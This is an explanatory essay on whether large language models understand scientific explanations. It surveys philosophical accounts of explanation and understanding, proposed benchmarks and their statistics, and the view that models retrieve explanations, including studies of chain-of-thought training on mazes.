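# Whether large language models understand scientific explanations, and how to test it

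## What scientific explanation and understanding are

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a user asks a chatbot why a pendulum slows down, it will answer that air resistance and friction at the pivot drain the pendulum's energy. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a program that can do this understands pendulums. On the ability view, understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it and draw correct inferences about it, so a program understands to the extent that it can do these things. On the retrieval view, language models recombine explanations from the text they learned from without understanding them. On the internal-structure view, understanding depends on the representations and computations inside the system, so its answers alone are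 not enough to determine whether it understands.

Much of this disagreement predates large language models. Philosophers had already argued for decades about what an explanation is and what understanding one consists of.

### Laws, causes and unity

A scientific explanation answers a why-question, either why a particular thing happened or why things of that kind happen. A description can be accurate without doing this. For example, a field guide can describe every bird in it correctly without explaining why any of them look or behave as they do.

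The modern debate starts with Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). One of its first examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury briefly drops before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the glass expands and the mercury sinks into the extra room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim divided this explanation into two sorts of statement. Some give the particular conditions, such as the hot water and the glass tube partly full of mercury. The rest are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, the statements entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

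On this account, an explanation is a valid deductive argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. The premises must be true and testable by experiment or observation, and they must include a law without which the conclusion would not follow. Hempel and Oppenheim held that if later evidence refutes an explanation, it was never correct, even if it seemed so at the time. Laws can be explained in the same way. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, given the mass and radius of the Earth. On this view, explanations also have the same form as predictions, and differ only in whether the outcome is already known.

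The best-known objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, uses the example of a flagpole. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ when the sun is at angle θ above the horizon. If the pole is ten metres tall and the sun is at 30 degrees, the shadow is about 17.3 metres long, and the derivation explains why. But one can also use the same law to validly derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. This second argument meets every condition too, yet nobody thinks the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow.

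Wesley Salmon devised a second example, which illustrates a similar problem with relevance. All men who take birth-control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them, so John Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are irrelevant to why he doesn't get pregnant. Salmon concluded that an explanation has to cite causes. A machine's text can likewise be true and logically in order but still fail to explain.

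James Woodward (1997) argued in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that explaining something means tracing what it depends on, which requires knowing how it would have differed under other conditions. Roughly, C causes E if an experimental change to C that could affect E only through C would change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a long, straight, evenly charged wire. At distance r the electric field has strength E = λ / (2π ε₀ r), where λ is the charge per unit length and ε₀ is a constant. One can derive the formula from Coulomb's law and the shape of the wire, and that derivation would have been enough for Hempel. But the same law and method also give the field of a wire bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet, and they show that changing the wire's colour would make no difference. A person who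 has the explanation can answer such what-if questions. Woodward's account also resolves the flagpole puzzle. Shortening the pole would shorten its shadow, but the shadow grows towards evening without any change in the pole, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse.

Woodward's account also allows for explanations of limited reach. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force with which a spring pulls back when stretched by X, but it fails if the spring is stretched too far. The law of gravitation holds over a much wider range of changes, though it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important. The wider the range, the more what-if questions one can answer. In biology and medicine, people often want a mechanism as well. A randomised trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery without revealing the parts and steps in between.

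A rival tradition holds that science explains phenomena by unifying them. Newton brought falling apples and orbiting planets under one theory, and Maxwell did the same for electricity and magnetism. Philip Kitcher tried to make the idea exact by proposing that science explains by deriving as many phenomena as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. He used this account to argue that a shadow's length does not explain a flagpole's height. We already explain the sizes of things by how they came into being and what has happened to them since, so a "size from shadow" pattern would add to the stock of patterns without adding any conclusions. This argument does not generalise. Newtonian mechanics works equally well in both directions of time, so we can use the same pattern to derive the planets' present positions from their future ones. The backward derivation is just as unified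 as the forward one, but it does not seem to be an explanation.

Philosophers have not fully settled which account of explanation is right, so what to ask a student or a machine depends on which account the examiner accepts. An examiner who follows Hempel asks for a derivation, while one who follows Woodward changes a condition and asks what would happen. The second kind of question is much harder to prepare for by reading.

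### Knowing why and understanding why

If a reliable friend tells you that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it had been in acid, you know why it turned red. Bradford Skow, who gives this example, holds that you do not yet understand why, because you have no idea how acid turns litmus red. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) uses a similar case from the same literature, in which a child learns from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows the cause but could not say how faulty wiring starts a fire.

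Repeating an explanation takes even less than that. An actor can deliver a lecture on superconductivity without believing or understanding any of it. A person can also be skilled at using a theory without believing it. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) mentions an expert astrologer who uses astrological theory fluently, perhaps for money, but thinks it is fantasy.

Understanding adds an ability, according to many of the philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Alison Hills calls this "cognitive control", the ability to draw inferences from the relation between a cause and its effect, and Henk de Regt bases his theory of scientific understanding on skill in using theories. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. This would explain why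 understanding is so hard to pass on. Someone can learn the time of the next train just by being told, but half a class can hear a fully correct explanation of type 2 diabetes and still not understand it.

Other philosophers think this overstates the gap. Kareem Khalifa holds that to understand is to know a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are not special. For minimal understanding, he requires only an approximately true belief that something explains the phenomenon. By this standard, the child in the faulty wiring example already understands a little. Stephen Grimm adds that if understanding always required knowing a mechanism, most everyday understanding would not count. For example, people can understand that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions without knowing how onions cause this.

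Both sides can accept that understanding comes in degrees, in which case much of their disagreement is about which standard to use. Wei observes that "The Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around" is an adequate explanation in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar. A child can understand orbits by the first standard and not by the second, so asking whether a language model understands them also requires naming a standard.

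The feeling of having understood an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is good. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are often very wrong.

Philosophers also dispute whether understanding requires truth, because much of science uses false models. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that no long-range forces act between molecules, although such forces exist. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik conclude that one can understand by means of a falsehood; Elgin compares an idealisation to a paint sample that is very slightly off but still shows you the colour. Michael Strevens instead concludes that setting the forces to zero does the explanation no harm, because they are too weak to affect the behaviour the law explains, and that doing so even indicates that they don't matter.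 On either view, someone grading an explanation has to decide whether a given falsehood makes a difference to the thing explained, rather than simply count the false sentences.

### How a language model comes to write explanations

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the two main stages of the training that sets these weights. In the first, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point, it uses all the preceding tokens to compute a probability for each token that might come next. A loss function scores this prediction, usually by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token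 that actually followed. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are built around a mechanism called attention. For each token, attention combines information from other tokens in the passage, weighted by relevance. This is how the network can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Repeating this process over many layers gives each token a representation that reflects its context.

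A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is poor at conversation. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it further on examples of good replies and then on human rankings of its answers.

Reasoning models get additional training on problems with answers that a program can check, typically in mathematics or coding. The model attempts each problem many times, writing intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever tended to come before correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used model of this kind. Because the reward usually depends on the final answer, the training doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought faithfully records how the model reached that answer.

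A language model's training text contains many explanations of why pendulums slow down, so a model that has learned to continue physics writing could produce a good one without understanding it, much as the child says "faulty wiring". Picking up some of the physics may also be the best way for a network to predict so much physics writing. We can't tell from the training objective which of these has happened. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. That inference ignores post-training, and it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

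Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given test. A model may do well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, because the questions or near copies were in its training data (contamination), or because a superficial cue happens to correlate with the right answers. It may also do badly for reasons that have little to do with that ability.

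### Two systems that predict a fall

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) draws on cognitive science, philosophy and computer science to address what would settle whether a machine understands, if neither its training objective nor a test score does. It starts by noting that every claim about machine understanding has the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is a target, and that people are careless about specifying both. S might be transformers in general, one trained model with frozen weights, that model with internet access, or the model together with the person prompting it. If a success depends on the person's hints, it should be credited to the model and the person together. T must also be specific, and "physics" is far too broad, because a system may understand free fall in a vacuum without understanding how a feather falls through air.

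Chen and colleagues describe two core accounts of what understanding is, and two further requirements that one may add to either. Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do, while model-based accounts define it by what the system contains, such as a representation that preserves the structure of the target.

The first of the added requirements concerns causal history. Suppose an image classifier sorts certain pictures into "class 949". On this view, it is a class of strawberries because the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. (The arguments from grounding concern whether text alone can give a language model a suitable connection to the world.) The other added requirement is experience. It sounds most plausible for grief or love, though some philosophers extend it to science. For example, seeing a bowling ball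 next to a peppercorn seems to give a person something more than learning that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth.

To show how much hangs on the choice, Chen and colleagues invent two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of observations: so far after one second, so far after two. On a certain test it gives the correct distance 83% of the time. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula leaves out the air, so it can be less accurate on the very cases that the table covers, and on the same test EQUATION scores 76%. (These percentages are part of the story. Nobody measured them.)

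Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because it scored 83 to EQUATION's 76, and he takes performance to be at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION. She considers a score only indirect evidence of understanding, and here she has better evidence because she can see that EQUATION contains the dependence of distance on time that produces the data, while LOOK-UP contains a list. They agree about every fact, so running the same test again would not resolve their disagreement.

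The verdict depends on the choice of test as well as the choice of account. An ability account can favour LOOK-UP if the test uses only times that are in the table. But for 2.5 seconds, which is not in the table, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP fails. Someone who cares only about performance can therefore prefer EQUATION, provided that performance includes cases the system has not met before.

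The difference is larger for Woodward's what-if questions, such as how far an object would fall in two seconds on the Moon. There g is about 1.6 m/s², so the formula gives 3.2 metres. EQUATION as described takes only a time as input, so someone would have to change g by hand, but it does contain a value of g that can be changed.

Dr Decode must say which internal properties count towards understanding and show that the system uses them. A person might have Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain and still misapply it all the time, and few would say that person understands it. Dr Benchmark has to justify inferring a general ability from a finite set of answers. If EQUATION does well on medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general or only those cases.

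Causal history complicates the comparison further. If the entries in LOOK-UP are real measurements, the table has a direct connection to real falls, including the effects of air, and might have some claim to understand that narrow target. Chen and colleagues don't specify where EQUATION came from. They also admit that experience offers no ready way to tell the two systems apart.

They endorse none of these accounts, and their argument does not require them to. They argue that a benchmark score can amount to understanding only on an ability-based account, and that on a model-based one it is evidence of something else. People already make this kind of inference when they license lawyers. A high bar exam score counts as good evidence of legal understanding because, in humans, it tends to come with relevant knowledge, abilities and experience, which may not be true of a machine.

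The example also makes the two doctors' task easier than it would be in practice, because it specifies what is inside each system. A language model has billions of unlabelled weights. It cannot be a pure LOOK-UP, because, as Millière and Buckner point out, models memorise some passages word for word but have a limited capacity to do so, and they produce text found nowhere in their training data. A model is not necessarily an EQUATION either, since it could resemble the table on one target and the formula on another. Both doctors would first have to find out which it resembles on each target.

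## The view that understanding is the ability to explain and infer

Dr Benchmark's method is more practical than Dr Decode's, because anyone can give a language model an exam but hardly anyone can read its weights. On the ability view, Dr Benchmark is also right in principle, since a thorough enough exam directly measures understanding in machines as well as students. Defenders of the view still have to say what such an exam must contain.

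### De Regt's two criteria

An influential answer comes from Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science who trained as a physicist. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), he traced his interest to a dispute in the 1920s. Heisenberg and others had formulated quantum mechanics using abstract matrices, and Schrödinger complained that physicists could not understand a theory that gave them no picture of the atom. Philosophers of science gave this complaint little weight. Those who followed Hempel treated understanding as the good feeling that comes with an explanation, and therefore as a matter for psychology.

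According to *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), de Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding a phenomenon and understanding a theory, and thinks the feeling matters less. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which de Regt co-wrote, quotes his criteria for the other two from his 2017 book. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if it has an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the observations and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

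The kinetic theory of gases illustrates this second criterion. It treats a gas as many moving molecules whose collisions with the walls of a container produce pressure. Someone familiar with the theory sees at once that heating a sealed tin raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A student who reaches the same result only by putting numbers into the ideal gas law has not yet shown that the theory is intelligible to her.

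She has not shown the opposite either. The criterion for theories is a sufficient condition for intelligibility but not a necessary one, so a theory might be intelligible without meeting it, and Barman and colleagues think it applies mainly to mathematical theories like those of physics. Intelligibility also changes over time. Many of Newton's contemporaries could not accept gravity acting across empty space, but later physicists were comfortable working with it. De Regt also allows that a false theory can give understanding. He thinks eighteenth-century chemists understood something by means of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, although Lavoisier's oxygen theory gave them more understanding. This implies that understanding comes in degrees, an idea his book did little to develop.

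### A mass on a spring, at three levels

Barman and colleagues adapted the criteria for use by an examiner. De Regt had asked when scientists understand a phenomenon, and they asked what an agent must be able to do. They separated having the relevant information from being able to build an explanation out of it, since an agent might manage one without the other. They replaced the recognition of qualitative consequences with Woodward's test, which is whether the agent can correctly infer what would happen under other conditions. They also treated understanding as a matter of degree. On their account, an agent understands a phenomenon to the extent that it has a sufficiently complete representation of it, can produce consistent and empirically adequate explanations of it, and can draw a broad range of correct inferences about how it would differ in other circumstances. What-questions test the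 first of these, why-questions the second, and what-if questions the third.

Suppose a half-kilogram mass hangs from a spring with a constant k of 50 newtons per metre, and someone pulls it down slightly and lets go. What-questions ask for facts, such as what the spring constant is, what Hooke's law states, and what the period is (the time for one full bob, here about 0.63 seconds). A person with the right page open can answer all of these, and Barman and colleagues count looking things up as a legitimate way of having the information.

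No single fact answers a why-question. For example, why does a mass hanging from a spring bob up and down rather than return to its resting place and stop? When the mass is below that place, the spring pulls up harder than gravity pulls down, so the mass speeds up on the way back and overshoots. Above the resting place, gravity is the stronger force, and the same thing happens in reverse. Hooke's law and Newton's second law together give an acceleration of −(k/m)x at displacement x from the resting place, and the resulting motion has period T = 2π√(m/k).

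An examiner can vary the why-question to catch someone who has only memorized an explanation. She might ask for a contrast, such as why a wide swing takes the same time as a narrow one rather than longer. (Twice the distance brings twice the force.) Or she might ask why two different things behave alike, such as why a mass on a spring and a gently swinging pendulum both keep steady time. Barman and colleagues recommend unusual contrasts because the answers are harder to find or remember.

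What-if questions can be easier or harder, and the easier kind ask about a quantity inside the model. If someone swaps the spring for one four times as stiff, k becomes 200 and the period halves to 0.31 seconds. Even without the formula, one can tell that the period gets shorter, because a stiffer spring pulls harder at the same distance and brings the mass back sooner. Asking what would happen on the Moon is the same kind of question, though more people get it wrong. The mass would hang higher but bob at the same rate, since g doesn't appear in the formula for the period, whereas a pendulum would slow down.

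If the spring breaks, no value of k describes what happens, and setting k = 0 in the formula only produces a division by zero. The mass falls, though it first rises a little further if it was moving up when the spring broke. To predict this, one has to know what the formula describes and that it no longer applies. Barman and colleagues put such knowledge of an explanation's limits at their highest level.

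The agent's score depends on how many questions it answers correctly, and some questions count more than others. Specialists in each field write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. How high a score is enough depends on the purpose.

A reviewer asked Barman and colleagues why what-if questions would not be enough on their own. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) takes roughly the view that they are enough, because anyone who can answer them can also answer the other two kinds. Barman and colleagues accept that premise but want to keep the lower levels, so that an examiner can distinguish an agent that explains well but cannot yet reason about changed conditions from one that knows nothing. A better reason to keep them is that the premise is doubtful for machines. People tend to acquire these abilities in order, but software may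 not. An ordinary simulation program can calculate the period of oscillation for any mass and any spring, yet it cannot answer a single why-question.

### Why the mechanism should not matter

Critics often argue that language models do not understand because they do not work as brains do. Barman and colleagues cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argued in 2023 that these systems do not reason or resemble the processes in animal brains. Barman and colleagues reply that nobody has shown why understanding should require a particular mechanism. They add that we never apply this standard to each other. A physics teacher judges whether a student understands springs by setting problems, without knowing what the student's neurons are doing.

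They also attack the picture of understanding that makes the mechanism seem important. If understanding were a species of knowledge, it would consist of true beliefs of the right sort, and an examiner would ideally look for the beliefs. But scientists understand gases by means of idealised models that are not true. What counts as understanding also varies between disciplines and periods, in a way that is hard to square with understanding being a kind of knowledge. And one can know a great many facts about hibernation without understanding why bears do it. Barman and colleagues conclude that the crucial ingredient is the skill of using knowledge, and skill shows in performance. (Even knowledge, they point out, we only ever detect through someone's answers.)

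Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, are less sympathetic to critics who say that language models lack semantics or a model of the world. These critics rarely say what would count as having either, such as whether linking the model's words to a database of facts would be enough. Without such a criterion, Leyton-Brown and Shoham think it is pointless to argue about whether a world model is necessary. They follow the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is our idea of its practical effects. On this view, if two systems behave identically in every situation, it makes no sense to say that only one of them understands.

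The argument from exams is weaker than it looks because a machine may lack what usually accompanies a high score in people, as Chen and colleagues observed of the bar exam. But a defender of the ability view can accept this and add more tasks to the exam. If a person who passes the bar can also advise a client and notice a badly drafted contract, the examiner should test the machine on those tasks too. It would take a further argument to show that no exam could cover enough.

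Some philosophers who tie understanding to skill do not credit machines with it. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, distinguishes skills from mere abilities: a skill is specific to a task and can be learned, and its holder has some cognitive control over when to use it. He denies that any current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding. De Regt is unsure. He said of machines that do well on such questions, "I'm still hesitant to say that it's real understanding" (Brain Inspired, November 2025). His own account requires the agent to have an intelligible theory, and he admitted that the question-based measure drops this requirement. A test could restore part of it by asking only for qualitative answers and forbidding calculation. Whether a network that passes such a test has a theory, or something that functions as one, depends on its internal workings.

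### What became of the benchmark

At the end of their 2024 paper, Barman and colleagues called on physicists, chemists and others to write tests of this kind and pool them in a Scientific Understanding Benchmark. The group then began work on physics. *Towards a Large Physics Benchmark* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which physicists with doctorates submit questions, at least three other experts check each one, and all of them rate its difficulty from 1 to 5. A model's score for understanding is the sum of the difficulty ratings of the questions it answers correctly. Its score for creativity is calculated the same way, from ratings of how surprising each question's correct answer is.

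The July 2025 paper contained only a few sample questions. Four models (ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3 and Claude Sonnet 4) answered all four multiple-choice and algebra questions correctly. Barman and colleagues also asked six models to write a program that picks out particle collisions producing four top quarks. They scored each program by the probability that it ranks a genuine event above a background one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's program reached 0.847 and the others about 0.82. Networks physicists had designed for the task scored between 0.840 and 0.873. In November 2025 de Regt said the group was still building the benchmark.

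The sample questions have also moved away from the original idea. One asks why the Higgs boson decays mostly to b quarks. A full answer is that the Higgs couples more strongly to heavier particles, that it is too light to decay into a pair of top quarks, and that b quarks are the heaviest quarks left. But the model only has to choose among four options. One of these, that the Higgs decays mostly to photons, contradicts the question, and another, that b quarks are the lightest quarks, is false. A test-taker can eliminate options like these without being able to explain anything. What-if questions are no longer a separate category, and the difficulty rating has to replace the earlier three levels. These changes make grading easy but remove most of what made the 2024 proposal interesting.

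### Answers over a whole domain

Leyton-Brown and Shoham discuss at length how many questions an examiner needs, but say little about which kinds matter. For them, one always understands a particular domain, which consists of a set of questions, the probability that each will come up, and a rule that scores any answer between 0 and 1. Arithmetic for a fifteen-year-old and arithmetic for a Fields medallist are different domains. If a question belongs to a domain, so do its natural rephrasings.

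An agent understands the domain if it meets two conditions. Its average score over all the questions must reach a passing grade, for instance 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0, must be negligible, for instance below one in a thousand. The second condition is needed because a high average can hide ridiculous answers. We would doubt that a doctor understood medicine if she was right nine times in ten and prescribed bleach on the tenth. "I don't know" counts as an answer, and its score depends on the question. It is a poor answer to "what is 1 + 1?" but an excellent one to whether P equals NP, which was an open problem in computer science when Leyton-Brown and Shoham wrote.

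No examiner can ask every question in a domain of any interest, but one who draws questions at random can learn a lot from a modest number. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability that the average over n random questions misses the true average by more than ε to at most 2e^(−2nε²). To fix a model's accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence, one sets ε and this probability both to 0.05 and solves for n:

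n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 738

The formula does not depend on the size of the domain, so 738 questions are enough for school mechanics or for all of physics, provided that the examiner draws them at random from the whole domain.

Ruling out rare failures takes a different calculation. A model that fails on 1% of questions has a 0.99ⁿ chance of answering n of them correctly. This chance drops below 5% at n = 299, so after about 300 faultless answers an examiner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. If she plans to tolerate one failure, she needs about 473 questions. To show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 faultless answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham, who use a tighter bound than Hoeffding's, suggest as a rule of thumb 1,000 questions for the average score and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. If a person grades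 each answer for $10, grading 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the examiner must pay again whenever the developer retrains the model.

An explanation can reduce the number of questions an examiner needs to ask, because a good one contains a procedure that works for many questions besides the one that prompted it. Someone who produces T = 2π√(m/k), and can use it, has in effect answered every question about the period of an ideal spring. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the example of a domain that is half multiplication and half literature. If the agent gives a correct method of multiplying, the examiner can ask only about literature. An uncertainty of 10 points on that half is only 5 points on the whole, so by the formula above she needs 185 questions, about 550 fewer than without the explanation.

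The saving depends on two assumptions that Leyton-Brown and Shoham state openly: that the agent used the procedure it offers, and that it would use it reliably. There is reason to doubt both for language models, since a model can recite the rule for long multiplication and then get the product wrong. The examiner can remove the doubt about reliability by asking the model to write its method as code and running it. But then she is testing the model together with the computer that runs the code, so a pass should be credited to both.

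In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that language models met their definition only in narrow domains, such as the capital cities of countries. That verdict is out of date for today's models, and newer work shows how hard it has become to tell whether a model meets the definition. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions by experts. Graders had rejected the answers to 98 of them. The benchmark was at fault in 86 of these cases, the grader in 4, and the model in only 8. Of 50 expert questions on condensed matter theory, 30 had errors. Asking more questions reduces sampling error, but the results will still be misleading if two in five questions are faulty. An examiner also can't certify a failure rate below 1% with an answer key that is wrong more than 1% of the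 time.

### Teaching as a test

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) begins with an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment. Krenn and colleagues think scientists would not be satisfied with it and would want to know how it arrived at its predictions, so that they could apply the idea to new problems without consulting it each time. They also asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them to new ideas. The scientists described programs that worked like microscopes and programs that supplied inspiration, but in every case a person had done the understanding.

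They proposed two conditions for recognising a program that gains scientific understanding itself, either of which would be sufficient. The first, adapted from de Regt, is that the program can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. They based a test on the second condition. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory and its qualitative consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot tell the quality of their non-trivial explanations apart across various contexts, the teacher has scientific understanding.

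Barman and colleagues raised three objections. First, a teacher who understands the theory perfectly will fail if the student is a bad learner. This objection is limited, because Krenn and colleagues offered passing only as a sufficient condition for understanding and need not conclude anything from a failure. Second, and more seriously, a teacher who is wrong about springs will pass if the student learns the same mistake, because their explanations will match. Third, nobody has said which explanations count as non-trivial or how many contexts the referee must try, so the result may depend on who the referee is. Krenn and colleagues concede that their test will leave some cases undecided.

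Barman and colleagues propose replacing the referee's comparison with tests. The student takes a test, talks to the teacher, and then takes a second test that covers the same material with different questions. The rise in the student's score measures how much understanding the teacher has passed on. The teacher also takes its own test. This deals with the ignorant pair, because answers are judged by an independent standard, and the new questions make it harder for the student to raise its score by repeating what the teacher said.

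However, most of the evidence that the teacher understands has to come from the teacher's own test. A well-written textbook would also raise the student's score, and no one thinks a textbook understands mechanics. Experiments on what learners gain from a model's explanations therefore measure how useful the explanations are, but not whether the model understood them.

### The look-up table that passes

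Every test so far judges a system by its answers, and an old objection is that a system could answer correctly without understanding anything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation of a given length and only looks up the next line. Similarly, a table could list every question in a domain with its correct answer. The table seems to understand nothing, yet it would get full marks on Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test. If it also contained explanations and answers to what-if questions, it would get full marks on Barman and colleagues' test too.

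The usual reply is to test the system on new cases, as the question about 2.5 seconds did with LOOK-UP. Random questions would quickly expose the gaps even in a much larger table. If a table covers 90% of a domain and has no answers for the rest, its chance of answering 300 random questions correctly is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. With 99% coverage, it would still pass only about one time in twenty. No one could build a nearly complete table either. Predicting where the mass on the spring will be at a given moment requires its weight, the stiffness of the spring, the initial pull, the air resistance and the time elapsed. At a thousand values each, the table would need a million billion entries for one type of question in one wording, whereas two lines of physics would answer them all. Any system of realistic size that keeps answering new questions correctly must therefore be exploiting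 some regularity, and on the ability view, that is most of what understanding means.

Block's defenders can still appeal to the complete table, since he needed it only to be conceivable. Given their pragmatism, Leyton-Brown and Shoham must say that the table understands. Others reply that somebody must have worked out the entries, and that this person has the understanding. This is plausible, but it concedes Block's point, because it makes understanding depend on where the answers came from as well as on whether they are right.

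The "new cases" in a test may not be new to an actual language model. The figure of 2 in 100 trillion holds only if the examiner draws questions from the whole domain. In practice, examiners tend to draw them from textbooks, past papers and published problem sets, the part of physics that a model trained on trillions of words is most likely to have seen.

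## The view that language models retrieve explanations without understanding them

The retrieval view holds that language models repeat explanations without understanding them, roughly like the child who says "faulty wiring". A model that has read most of the world's physics textbooks might pass a physics exam this way. Some defenders of the view make a claim about how models produce their answers, which experiments can support or undermine. Others argue that understanding requires something text cannot supply, in which case a model would not understand pendulums even if it answered every question about them correctly.

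### Approximate retrieval

The best-known account of how this retrieval works comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies automated planning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argued that a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model therefore blends many passages and may not reproduce any of them correctly. Kambhampati called this approximate retrieval and thought it explained both the models' apparent creativity and their confident falsehoods.

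A question about why a pendulum slows down resembles thousands of passages in which "air resistance" and "friction" come next, so a model of this sort could answer it well without representing energy. Unlike LOOK-UP, the model could also produce new sentences. Kambhampati compared the problem of detecting whether a model answers this way to the interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has practised interview questions.

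If this view is right, a model should do well on a problem only to the extent that the problem resembles its training text. Kambhampati's group asked GPT-4 for plans to restack a set of blocks. It got about 30% right, and far fewer after the researchers renamed the objects and moves. Ordinary planning software still solved the renamed problems without difficulty.

OpenAI's o1 led the group to revise its view. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) called o1 "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs" and described the change as one from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning. Kambhampati has since partly reversed that revision. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he places reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. His working hypothesis is that a chain of thought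 fills the model's context with text that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, and does not record any steps of reasoning. In the same way, people can jog their memory by mumbling almost any words to themselves.

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to explanations. They imagine someone asking a chatbot why a car might not start on a cold morning. The chatbot suggests a weak battery or thick oil, and adds that "based on your description" the battery is more likely, though nothing in the description favoured the battery. On this account, the model has learned to pick a likeliest cause because people often end such answers that way. It would likewise predict the word "fire" after "smoke" rather than infer that there is a fire, as a person who sees smoke would.

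The example illustrates well what retrieval would look like, but it does not show that models only retrieve. Floridi and colleagues argue largely from the fact that models learn to predict text, an inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Floridi and colleagues also point out that a model trained only on astrology would give astrological explanations, but so would a person who had read nothing else. This shows that models depend on their sources, as students do.

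### Chains of thought that mean nothing

Kambhampati's current hypothesis predicts that a chain of thought should help even when its content is wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, a study from his group, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this on mazes. They trained small transformers, with about 380 million weights, from scratch so that no other training data could interfere. Each training example had a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, a path through it, and a log of the search that found the path. The search used A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first, so a program could check every line of the log.

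The researchers then shuffled the logs so that each maze came with another maze's log. They trained one model on 500,000 examples with the right logs, one on the same mazes with the wrong logs, and one on mazes and paths alone. On 1,000 new mazes of the same type, the model trained without logs found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on the right logs and 83.3% for the model trained on the wrong ones. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 89.6% for the right logs and 99.5% for the wrong ones. Accuracy fell when only some of the logs were wrong, which suggests that the model benefits more from a consistent format than from correct content.

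Even models trained on correct logs did not always follow the logs they wrote. In a version of the experiment with cave-like mazes, about one in five correct paths came after a log that contained an error. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a similar pattern in larger, pretrained models. When they fine-tuned such models to answer questions, training on false intermediate steps with correct answers worked better than training on true steps.

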